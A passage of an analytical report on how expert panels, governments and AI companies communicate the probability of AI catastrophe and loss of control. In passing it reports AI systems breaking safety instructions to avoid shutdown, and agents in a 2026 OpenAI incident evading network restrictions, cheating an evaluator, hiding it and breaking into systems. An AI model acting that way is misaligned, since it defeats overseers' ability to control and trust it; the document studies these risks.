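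In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a trustworthy probability needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory, such as the physics that lets astronomers predict an asteroid's path. They say extinction by AI has neither, so estimates of its probability are guesses. In their view, a forecaster's good record on elections doesn't prove any skill at judging unprecedented disasters. They add that a government should be able to justify restrictions to citizens who don't share its guesses.

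The Delphi study gives a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for catastrophe from dangerous capabilities. This fairly narrow range measures how much the average might change with a different sample of experts. It doesn't measure whether the experts are right, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the survey results directly.

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check, and a recent one may prove too cautious. In April 2026 the best AI systems could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert an hour and a half. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the longitudinal panel's median expert expected this task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to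 the forecast with more than seven months of the year left. If experts underestimate the speed of progress, they may also underestimate the risk, because their estimates of the probability of catastrophe by 2100 are five times higher if progress is rapid.

Grace replies to sceptics that every policy rests on a guess about the future. A government that does nothing has guessed that the danger is small. She accepts that the survey's figures are rough, but thinks many informed guesses are usually better than the unstated guess of the official who decides.

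A decision may not require a precise probability, so the two sides disagree less than they appear to. Suppose a precaution would reliably prevent a catastrophe and costs a thousandth as much as the catastrophe. It is worth taking at any probability above about 0.1%, so even the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration should want it. If it cost a tenth as much, the threshold would be about 10% and only the concerned group would want it. Reporting requirements like those Casper and his colleagues favour are cheap and probably meet the lower threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much stronger against expensive restrictions, because the choice then depends on whose guess the government believes.

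### Filtering or disagreement

Casper and Kapoor both helped to write the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. The team included people with such different views that "experts disagree" may accurately describe what it thought. The surveys also support that description, since informed people's estimates differed by a factor of more than 100 even after long discussion. The surveys do not show that the report's writers published something other than what they privately believed.

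Bengio's own statements come closest to showing that. In 2023 he spoke of a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", a figure that does not appear in the report's section on loss of control. In September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he told governments that they faced "an unprecedented threat". But he was speaking after incidents in which, he said, AI agents had escaped containment and launched cyberattacks, and those incidents came months after the report. The report also carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent its chair's views. It would be proper for a chair to keep a personal estimate out of a joint assessment, and 20% is well above what most researchers told AI Impacts.

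The moderate wording may be about right for the next few years. If progress is slow, the panel's median estimate of the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 is less than one in a thousand, and a short summary can't include every danger of that size. The case for leaving this one out is weaker over a longer period, since the median estimate is 10% by 2100 if progress is rapid.

The omissions are easier to establish than the motives. The results of the 2022 tournament and the 2023 survey were available, and the International AI Safety Report could have printed the spread of estimates without endorsing any of them. It also mentions extinction in the chapter but not in the executive summary. These choices underreport the tail risk, even if nobody intended them to.

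To find out whether the writers' beliefs were more alarming than their text, we would need their individual estimates. Six of the report's writers also co-authored the Delphi study, and many of the study's co-authors answered its questions, but Saeri's team kept the answers anonymous. The report's writers could survey themselves the same way, submitting anonymous estimates before they start drafting the next edition and publishing the results with it.

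## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

Yoshua Bengio co-chairs a second official assessment of AI, which the United Nations set up to inform all its member states. Like the International AI Safety Report, it warns of catastrophe without giving a probability. But on the day it came out, its other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, told reporters that the text was only the minimum its authors could agree on. In the climate and finance cases, insiders made similar remarks only in interviews, often years later.

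### Forty members and six weeks

The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. In February 2026 it appointed 40 experts from 37 countries to three-year terms, including computer scientists, doctors, economists and a philosopher. Members serve in a personal capacity, and what they write doesn't need approval from governments or UN officials. The panel reports once a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and can publish shorter briefs in between.

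The panel's members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, a few days before governments gathered in Geneva to discuss AI. They held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Ressa said the writing took about a month and a half. The next annual report should be ready for a second intergovernmental meeting in May 2027, according to the UN's page for the *Preliminary Report*.

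Six weeks gave 40 people who had never worked together very little time to settle a serious disagreement. The quickest way to deal with a disputed sentence is to delete it, so haste alone could have led them to cut some of the more alarming claims and some of the more reassuring ones.

### The panel's rules

The panel promises a "balanced" analysis, which it defines as evaluating empirical data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". This is a better rule than giving each side equal space. A panel that followed it could report a 5% chance of catastrophe if the evidence supported that figure. But the rule is hard to apply to a catastrophe that has never happened, because there is very little empirical data on it. The definition doesn't specify how much weight to give to theory or to what experts expect.

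The panel has described two different standards of agreement. It claims a "broad consensus" in the report's disclaimer and adds that no member has to endorse every point. At the launch, Ressa called the contents "the minimum we all agree on". If 35 members wanted to write that a catastrophe was reasonably likely and five objected, the panel could print the sentence under the first standard, but the five could block it under the second. It isn't clear which standard members followed.

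The panel's mandate is to document scientific consensus and disagreements while staying "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". At the launch, a reporter from the news agency AFP asked whether the panel should at least tell governments if some path could end humanity. Bengio answered that people distort the truth when they mix it with their preferences, and cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example.

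That is a good reason for a scientific panel not to recommend policies, but it doesn't justify leaving out probabilities, since putting the chance of a catastrophe at 5% is not a recommendation. The panel applies the rule loosely elsewhere. It writes that agentic AI, meaning systems that act on their own to complete a task, "demands action", and that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies build safer systems.

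### Catastrophe in the preliminary report

In the executive summary, the panel warns that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and effective risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The word "may" could mean a chance of one in a million or nine in ten, and the panel doesn't define a catastrophe. Its first example is that AI may help novices with malicious uses ranging from fraud and disinformation to biotechnology, so the warning seems to cover harms as different in scale as the defrauding of one person and an engineered pandemic.

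The summary is plainer about control. The panel writes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking", and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems have already broken safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. These findings are serious, but the lack of a guarantee reveals little about how likely a disaster is. Nobody can guarantee that an airliner won't crash, but people fly because they know roughly how rare crashes are.

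A minister would not find that kind of information in the full text. The panel doesn't define loss of control, estimate its likelihood, or record any disagreement about it among its members or other experts. It uses no scale of confidence and never mentions extinction. The main passage on loss of control is one of nine points about AI agents and is about 80 words long. It cites no source for the claim that the risk "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more freedom to act. In a later chapter, the panel writes that methods for retaining control remain underdeveloped, and cites a single paper from 2015.

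The report gives much more space to other subjects, with text boxes on school tutoring, food security, election deepfakes and deaths linked to flattering chatbots, but none on loss of control. Space is a poor measure of how seriously a panel takes a risk, as are the counts of temperatures in IPCC reports, and a panel has good reason to describe harms that people are already suffering. The missing sources are harder to excuse, because Ressa said that the most contested findings needed the most evidence, and the panel shows readers hardly any for its finding on loss of control.

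By not recording disagreement among experts, the UN panel could mislead readers in either direction. The International AI Safety Report noted that some experts find loss of control implausible. The panel mentions neither these sceptics nor the experts who think it likely, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the whole field is worried.

### Forecasts for the economy but not for control

The panel was willing to publish uncertain forecasts about the economy. It cites a conservative estimate that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, and others that it will raise economic output by 5 to 7%. It also describes an extreme scenario in which machines take over nearly all work, output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply. In a survey it cites of economists, AI researchers, policy specialists and superforecasters, the median forecast was that AI would contribute about 1.2%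 a year to American productivity growth by 2030.

Similar groups had already answered surveys about AI catastrophe, and the panel could have summarised the results in a sentence or two. It included a scenario of tenfold output even though no record of past events supports it. This weakens one possible defence of the omission, that economists can check a productivity forecast within a few years but nobody can check a forecast of human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a similar objection to extinction probabilities.

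The panel also lists seven areas in which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". The table shows how it treated four subjects.

| Subject | Forecasts in numbers | Differences between experts | Listed as an evidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity and growth | yes | yes | yes |
| Environmental damage | no | no | yes |
| Chemical and biological attacks | no | no | yes |
| Loss of control | no | no | no |

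The panel calls its list a set of examples, so it presumably did not mean that the science of loss of control is settled. Still, it is odd that the list omits loss of control. In 2007 the IPCC declined to quantify faster ice loss and said it knew too little to do so. In July 2026 the UN panel gave no estimate of the likelihood of losing control of AI and did not explain why.

The report does explain why it leaves out autonomous weapons and any catastrophe that begins with military use of AI. The General Assembly limited the panel to civilian uses. Because governments set this limit, the omission isn't evidence of scientists' restraint. But the explanation comes near the end of the report, so someone who reads only the executive summary would not know that military risks are missing.

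### The floor and the ceiling

The co-chairs used stronger language elsewhere that day. In a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), Bengio said science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would never do "catastrophic harm", either on its own or in the hands of malicious people. Ressa said the risks to "our species" were too high. The two also published a personal message, quoted in Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, warning that the race for competitive advantage is "leading the world into risks whose magnitude is grossly underestimated".

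Ressa went further at the press briefing, telling reporters that they were receiving "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She explained that when 40 scientists from different backgrounds have to agree, they "build toward the center" rather than drift towards the most alarming claim.

These quotations come from a United Nations transcript produced by speech-recognition software. It is not an official record and garbles several names, including Bengio's. But it closely matches the official text of the Secretary-General's opening remarks (United Nations, 2026), and Ressa spoke of "the floor of the danger" again later in the briefing, so the word "floor" is probably right. Her exact words are in the hour-long recording, UN Web TV's *Launch of the preliminary report*.

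Her account closely resembles the mechanism that Patt and the *Discerning Experts* team inferred from older assessments: panels publish what everyone can accept. It is better evidence in one respect, because she was describing a process that she had taken part in and that had only just ended.

A unanimity rule would still allow the panel to publish the range of its members' estimates, rather than only the lowest. Suppose the most sceptical member puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and the most worried puts it at 30%. All 40 members could agree that their estimates range from 0.1% to 30%, so publishing both figures would require no more agreement about the danger than publishing only the lower one.

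Bengio told reporters that AI progress might stall within a month or continue exponentially, and that AI might begin to design better versions of itself. Some people at AI companies thought this could happen in 18 months to two years. Bengio said he was agnostic but wanted to warn governments that it could happen and that they weren't ready.

The panel's report lists short-, medium- and long-term developments in a single sequence without dates, with self-improving agents in the last group. A reader could easily assume that these agents are decades away, and would not learn from the sequence that progress might stop altogether. The report is therefore vaguer than Bengio's remarks about both fast and slow progress.

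### Whose concern was it?

Ressa's remark is good evidence that the report is milder than some of its authors' views, but it doesn't show that they privately gave a high probability to losing control of AI. She told reporters that control was "not guaranteed", but said the danger that kept her up at night was the spread of lies through a society's sources of information. The passages that Media Rights Agenda quotes from the personal message mostly concern the power of a few companies and governments. Much of the worry that went beyond the report may therefore have been about democracy.

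The co-chairs may also be more worried than most of their colleagues. In 2023, Bengio publicly put the probability of catastrophe at 20%, and at the briefing Ressa compared herself to Cassandra, the prophet of Greek myth whom nobody believed. The other members elected them, which suggests trust but not necessarily agreement. People launching a report also have an incentive to make it sound urgent.

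But the omission would matter even if the members didn't share the co-chairs' views. If they resembled the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median member would put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 5%, which is far below Bengio's figure but still a tail risk worth reporting. If nearly all of them thought the chance was one in a million, the sentence about catastrophic outcomes would probably alarm readers more than it should. Only the members' individual estimates could show which case is closer to the truth, and the panel hasn't published any.

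### The September brief

In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI returned to the subject of loss of control after an incident at OpenAI. Between May and July, AI agents in the company's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The panel's account, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, draws on both companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR and wider research.

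The panel was much clearer about uncertainty this time. It defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own, and said it had not estimated the probability or timing of a severe case. The accompanying press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), says that the panel neither predicts such a case nor treats the uncertainty "as evidence that these systems will stay controllable".

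The second statement is valuable because the panel directly warned readers against a common mistake, which is to assume that a missing number is a small one. The panel also wrote that stopping the incident did not show that humans would keep control of more capable agents.

Bengio said in the press release that three conditions for loss of control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The International AI Safety Report, drawing largely on experiments, had described nearly the same three conditions: a goal that conflicts with people's intentions, the ability to pursue it and the opportunity to do so. "Not a laboratory" is slightly overstated, because the agents were still in training and testing, but the systems they broke into were real.

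How much the incident should change an estimate of the risk depends on what caused it. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that humans will eventually lose control of AI. If such an incident is three times as likely in a world where that happens as in one where it doesn't, the official should raise the estimate to about 14%. If careless security would make the incident equally likely in both worlds, the estimate should stay at 5%.

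The panel takes both explanations seriously. In the press release, it says the immediate lesson is about a failure to follow basic cybersecurity practices. It is more worried that agents may acquire their own goals from the way companies now train them, and then hide what they are doing. It doesn't say how much weight to give each explanation, so officials don't know how worried to be.

### Critics of the panel

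Some researchers think the panel gives too much weight to loss of control. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the September brief treats a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical problem with AI models. They want more attention to companies' legal liability and question why the panel chose this incident for its first brief. They would presumably say that the incident was about equally probable in both worlds in the official's calculation.

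They are right that a company should be responsible for what its agents do, but this doesn't make loss of control less likely. A company can be liable for an agent that nobody can stop. The panel had also acknowledged the security failures, at least in its press release.

Their question about the choice of subject is better. In July the panel had named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of regulation as possible topics for its briefs, but its first brief covered the most dramatic AI incident of the summer. This choice is evidence against a strong norm of moderation, at least once there was a real event to discuss. The contrast with the July report suggests that the panel finds it easier to write about loss of control when it can point to an actual incident.

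Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the July report, in an apparent attempt at neutrality, defines AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it. The panel does write in its chapter on information and democracy that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm. But if Salvaggio is right, a wish to appear neutral can make a report vague about who is responsible for a danger as well as how large it is.

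The panel's independence is also in dispute. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, reported that the panel has close ties to donors who helped finance OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after his investigation. Such ties could bias a report in either direction, because a donor with money in an AI company might prefer a reassuring assessment, while one who gives to AI safety causes might prefer an alarming one. The ties alone don't show that anyone changed the text.

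Before Ahmed's article appeared, the UN had said that its officials do not direct the panel's scientific work or review its findings. The July report names the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors to the work. Each panel member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. That promise protects against direct interference, but a member could keep it and still hesitate to offend a donor.

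## AI in government risk registers and in companies' risk reports

The British and American governments have both put AI in a risk category without a number. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rates catastrophic risk with words such as "low" that could mean very different probabilities. Government risk registers and company risk reports ought to be more definite than a scientific panel's warning that AI may lead to catastrophe, which can leave the danger uncategorized. Officials who keep a risk register have to categorize it, and a company has to decide whether its newest model is safe enough to release.

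### Where British officials put AI

The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on 14 July. The register covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the government's guide. Seven of the risks are new, and Defence Online (2026) reports that they include interference in the democratic process and several cyber threats. Officials score these risks for likelihood and impact but don't score AI.

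They divide risks into acute ones, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, and chronic ones, which erode the economy, security or way of life over many years. They class AI as chronic, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. AI affects the scored risks only indirectly. The officials responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks could make it worse, and the guide gives the example of AI making cyber attacks faster and easier to launch.

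Treating AI as a chronic risk works well for gradual harms such as job losses, but an AI system could escape human control in a week. Climate change is also a chronic risk, yet its sudden effects, such as floods and heatwaves, have their own entries on the grid. The guide's list of the most significant risks has no such entry for loss of control. A lack of precedent can't fully explain the omission, because officials scored the risk of a nuclear miscalculation between other countries, although no such mistake has ever led to a nuclear war. The government also keeps some sensitive risks out of the public register, so the classified version may differ.

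Before 2020, officials left out only risks with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance over five years. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gave a 0.08% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030 if AI progress was slow, which is 16 times that cutoff. Officials may still think loss of control is too improbable to include, since their reasonable worst cases exclude "highly unlikely extremes".

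The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in 2025, covers AI and 25 other long-term risks. Its four-page entry on AI concentrates on the most capable models and mentions "serious and novel security risks". It then discusses biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, job losses and an arms race between countries. A diagram adds that someone might use AI to design bioweapons. The entry has no score for likelihood or impact and doesn't mention loss of control.

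The officials explain that ordinary probability assessments work less well for chronic risks because these last so long and affect so many systems. That is reasonable for a trend, which does not happen at a single moment, but less convincing for a specific event within the trend, such as operators being unable to shut down an AI system.

The same document comes close to making moderation an instruction. The officials warn organisations that run workshops on these risks against "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives", because the future will probably be a mix of good and bad. Although sensible for making a central estimate, this advice is poorly suited to identifying tail risks. But the officials also tell participants not to reject anything as too improbable, and there is no evidence that the advice about dystopias affected the entry on AI.

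Officials had thought of loss of control. Asked in Parliament in February 2026 whether the next register would include it, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, made no commitment but replied that a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology already included such scenarios. He didn't say how likely the department thought they were. A week later a minister in that department, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that many experts take the possibility seriously. The government had described the danger in its papers but not placed it on the grid, just as officials before COVID-19 had described a wider outbreak but never scored it.

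The government has published at least one severe AI scenario elsewhere. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is meant to help officials test policies against different futures. In one of its five scenarios, AI progress takes off, the economy grows strongly, many people lose their jobs and the technology poses "severe risks", according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). The office says the document is "not a statement of policy".

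### An American law about catastrophe

American officials had less choice about whether to discuss the worst outcomes, because the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. The Act, as quoted in The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024), defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that causes human extinction, and a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to significantly harm or set back civilisation.

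*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at the American policy institute RAND, covers six hazards. The last column below converts its yearly rates into a chance over 30 years.

| Hazard | Likelihood in the summary | Chance over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3 km wide | once in about 10 million years | 0.0003% |
| Supervolcano | about once in 15,000 years | 0.2% |
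| Warming of more than 4 °C | less than 1% | no rate given |
| Nuclear war | negligible to more than 80% this century | no rate given |
| Severe pandemic | no number | no rate given |
| AI-enabled catastrophe | "deeply uncertain" | no rate given |

The most precise figures are for natural hazards that are very unlikely to strike soon, so someone who relied only on the numbers would worry about supervolcanoes before AI. Willis and colleagues warn against this mistake, which they compare to the proverbial search under a lamppost. Like the IPCC's guidance, they also warn against reading low confidence as low probability.

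They give two main reasons for not focusing on probabilities. There is so little evidence about new or poorly understood risks that they would have little confidence in any estimate, including one from a structured survey of experts. The six hazards are also so different that comparing them mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". They preferred to describe how each catastrophe could unfold and where someone could intervene. For AI, this produced a useful account of how systems can pursue the wrong goal, fail in unfamiliar conditions or help people who want to do harm.

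But they didn't apply their objection to numbers consistently. They wrote that nobody can know the true probability of nuclear war, yet they printed the range of published estimates for it. They also had estimates for AI, which they discussed in the AI chapter but left out of the summary table. In surveys from 2016 and 2022, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. A similar survey in 2019 found 2%. In a fourth study, 80 participants, including 32 with expertise in AI, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%. Printing "survey medians of 2 to 5%" in the table, with a warning about their quality, would have treated AI the same way as nuclear war.

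Saeri and colleagues later carried out the kind of expert survey that the RAND team had doubted. The experts gave each of 24 AI risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The survey shows that experts will answer such questions, but not that their answers are reliable.

### "No compelling evidence"

Willis's team write in the assessment that no report on catastrophic AI risks would be complete without discussing loss of control. They describe the fear that a highly capable system could have goals harmful to people, take resources from them and be too intelligent for them to stop. They consider the likelihood of this over a century "unknowable". They found "no compelling evidence" that it could happen within the 30 years specified in the law.

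This conclusion is stronger than the support they give for it. The footnote cites two works, one on AI consciousness and one on whether language models' sudden new abilities are a mirage. An AI system wouldn't need to be conscious to escape control, and it could become dangerous gradually. The study that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5% also covers a period within the 30 years. It didn't cover a takeover specifically, so its estimate is compatible with this conclusion, but the RAND team never explain how the two fit together.

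They raise a better objection when they ask what an uncontrolled system would do to cause a global catastrophe. Many accounts of loss of control are vague about this, but the chapter gives some possible answers when it describes how AI could contribute to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and failures of power or water supplies.

Some of the team's other judgements are less rigorous. In one table they list the risk from AI over the next decade as "increasing", but in the summary they say uncertainty makes it difficult to determine how the risk will change. Although they avoid probabilities elsewhere because the evidence is poor, they casually estimate that AI is about as likely to cause a global environmental catastrophe as humans are, "which seems high as it is".

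Leaving AI so vague created a gap in the team's planning. For each hazard, they listed ways to prevent the disaster, reduce the damage and recover afterwards. Under recovery from an AI catastrophe they wrote "not applicable", because how one might happen was too uncertain. Yet their list for nuclear war includes stockpiles of food and medicine and plans to keep the government running. Those would presumably help after many kinds of AI catastrophe too, and the team write in their final chapter that general preparations of this sort could reduce many of the risks, perhaps all.

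### What the legal duty changed

The Act probably affected what the government commissioned. It led to a public document that discusses extinction and human disempowerment by AI, while British officials, who had no such duty, published an entry on AI that left out loss of control. This comparison is weak evidence, because it covers only two documents, from countries that use different methods. The RAND report also includes a drastic option, a pause in AI development, among the ways to reduce the risk, which is hard to reconcile with a strong aversion to drama.

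The duty had less effect on the likelihood estimates. The team set out to estimate likelihoods "where feasible" and decided that this was not feasible for AI. A law that requires officials to cover a catastrophe doesn't stop them from writing that its likelihood is unknown. The 30-year limit may have made it easier to set loss of control aside, because the team could call the longer-term risk unknowable and the nearer one unsupported.

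In 2026 the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the framework requires an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, or what level of risk counts as too high.

### What Anthropic means by "low"

Companies know much more about their models than governments do. In a series of reports, Anthropic has rated the risk of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), considered whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe.

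| Assessment | Risk from misalignment |
|---|---|
| Models in use in summer 2025 | very low, but not fully negligible |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | very low, but not negligible |
| Claude Mythos Preview | very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | very low |
| Risk report, August 2026 | low |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | low |

In November 2026, Anthropic also rated one class of risk from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. Readers can tell from these ratings whether the risk is rising or falling, but not how large it is. The scale is so coarse that for Mythos Preview the company had to add that the risk was higher than before, since "very low" alone would have hidden the increase. Readers of the Bank of England's stability reports had the same difficulty in 2007.

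Other organisations' scales don't help interpret the word, because they conflict. The British government calls a 5 to 25% chance over five years "high", while the IPCC uses "very unlikely" for anything up to 10%, so a 7% chance would be "high" on one scale and "very unlikely" on the other.

Whether the rating covers one model or many also matters. Suppose "low" meant that each new model had a one in a thousand chance of contributing to a catastrophe. If AI companies released 50 such models over a few years, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 5%. If "low" meant one in 100,000, the chance would be about 0.05%, and most people would react to that figure very differently.

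Ratings such as "low" and "very low" are easy to confuse. In June 2026, a document from Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as "low" in the executive summary and "very low" in the body. The company corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. The error had overstated the company's assessment of the risk, but less than two months later Anthropic raised its general rating to "low".

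### The evidence behind the rating

The argument in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 had three main parts. Experience with earlier models and the company's training methods gave little reason to expect dangerous goals. Tests before release found no coherent dangerous goals. The model was also probably unable to undermine those tests, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks.

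The last part grows weaker as models improve. A system that can reliably complete long, difficult tasks is more useful but also better able to deceive its testers. Evidence from earlier models loses some of its value for the same reason.

Anthropic has been fairly candid about what could make its ratings wrong. While developing Mythos Preview, it found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It judged that these errors posed no significant danger for that model, but admitted that this standard of work would be "insufficient for more capable future models". It also limited its optimism about fixing alignment failures to the ones it had already found.

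The 186-page August 2026 report described a gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, that the company had failed to notice for 11 months. After disclosing the gap, the company worsened its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It still rated the risk from automated AI research as low, but with less confidence, because models scored so well on its best tests that the tests could no longer measure further progress.

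Ord and colleagues' formula allows for flaws like the classifier gap. Suppose a company calculates a risk of one in 10,000, assuming all its safeguards work. If there is a 5% chance that one has failed unnoticed, which would raise the risk to 1%, the total risk is about six in 10,000, most of it from the possible failure.

In August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain how its models behave, as it later explained when it released the 5.1 models. Treating poorer understanding as a reason to report a higher risk was a better way to handle uncertainty than leaving out what was poorly understood, as the IPCC had done in 2007. But Anthropic raised the rating only after the incidents, so the change is not evidence that its earlier rating of "very low" was right.

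### How a company's incentives differ from a panel's

A company doesn't need 40 scientists from different countries to agree on a sentence, so it should be under less pressure to print only the minimum everyone accepts. Its executives could choose to publish a probability. But they sell the product they are assessing, and a worrying rating could delay a release.

The company would bear only part of the cost of a catastrophe. In an invented example, a new model would earn its developer £10 billion, the developer is worth £500 billion, and a catastrophe would cost the world £10 trillion. The developer can't lose more than it is worth, so it profits on average from releasing the model if the chance of catastrophe is below about 2%. If society also gains £10 billion, the release is worthwhile for society only if the chance is below about 0.1%. Between those two figures, the company has a financial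 reason to call the risk low even though it is too high for society. Executives would presumably also care about surviving the catastrophe, but the British bankers who ran mild stress tests before 2008 had a similar reason not to examine their risks too closely.

Companies also have some incentive to disclose risks. Describing a model as dangerous can make it sound powerful, and a company that wants to be known for caution may gain from admitting faults. Anthropic does not plan to release a stronger internal system that it calls "Model 2", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi notes that this could be because the system is too dangerous or specialised for internal work. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could substitute for the company's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos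 5. Keeping such a model inside the company protects the public from misuse by customers, but does much less to prevent a loss of control that begins in the company's own systems.

Outside reviewers can offset some of these incentives. Anthropic published METR's review of the 2025 pilot report together with an internal one. METR's tests of the 5.1 models were also consistent with the company's low rating for automated research. But reviewers can find errors in a company's argument much more easily than they can check its final rating, because a rating without a number is hard to prove wrong.

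### What the law requires companies to report

The European Union comes closest to asking for numerical risk estimates. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk from their most advanced models, and they must always consider four risks, including loss of control. They must also describe foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing a model would no longer hold. But the code accepts estimates in words as well as figures, so a rating of "low" could be enough. The full reports go to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

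California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several kinds of behaviour, such as the model giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, but they don't have to include a probability.

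That threshold is far lower than the one in the federal Act of 2022. An accident that killed 51 people and one that ended humanity would both count as catastrophic, and a company could cover both with a single one-word rating. The word "material" creates the opposite problem, because a company might argue that a one in a thousand chance of extinction is too small to be material, although the expected loss would be eight million lives at today's population.

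SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This should discourage outright deception, but it might also encourage vagueness, because a lawyer could more easily attack a published figure of 0.01% than the words "very low".

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. These reports could eventually give assessors the record of near misses they need to estimate the risk of something worse. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, but they also know how many flights landed safely. AI incident reports alone don't provide an equivalent figure.

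## Ways of reporting an unlikely catastrophe

Assessors in other fields have found better ways to describe an unlikely disaster than a one-word rating, which hides how large the danger is, or a single pooled probability, which hides how much the experts disagree. These methods range from stories with no probability attached to charts that give the chance of many outcomes. Most of them could be adapted to AI.

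### Storylines

A storyline describes how an event could unfold and what would follow, without estimating how likely it is. The IPCC uses storylines for what it calls low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes. In the 2021 summary, Allan and colleagues drew one as a dashed curve above the ordinary sea-level projections to show what could happen if the ice sheets became unstable.

The curve is hard to miss because it is on the same 2021 chart as the ordinary projections. A planner who copied only the 2007 table would have missed the warning about faster ice loss. NZ SeaRise's *Shared socioeconomic pathways* also gives people in New Zealand projections to 2300 with fast-melting ice, and describes these projections as "extreme, but plausible".

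The dashed curve follows the 83rd percentile of a set of projections that include the unstable ice. About one in six of those projections is higher, so the curve does not show the worst case, though it is easy to read it that way. The chart also has a note that a rise of more than 15 metres by 2300 cannot be ruled out if emissions are high.

The label "low-likelihood" is also confusing, because the IPCC's definition covers outcomes whose probability is "low or not well known". In one of its figures, the IPCC applies the label to values of climate sensitivity outside the range it considers at least 90% likely to contain the true value, so the chance of such a value is at most 10%. For the unstable ice sheets, it uses the same label without estimating a probability.

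The IPCC may drop the "low likelihood" label. In November 2025 it held a workshop in Paris with the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), which coordinates international climate research. According to WCRP and IPCC's *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (2026), the participants agreed that "low likelihood" wrongly implies that the IPCC has assessed the probability and found it low. They suggested the term "High Impact Potential" events instead. They also wanted storylines, such as one in which the Atlantic circulation has collapsed, and diagrams comparing climate risks with and without such events.

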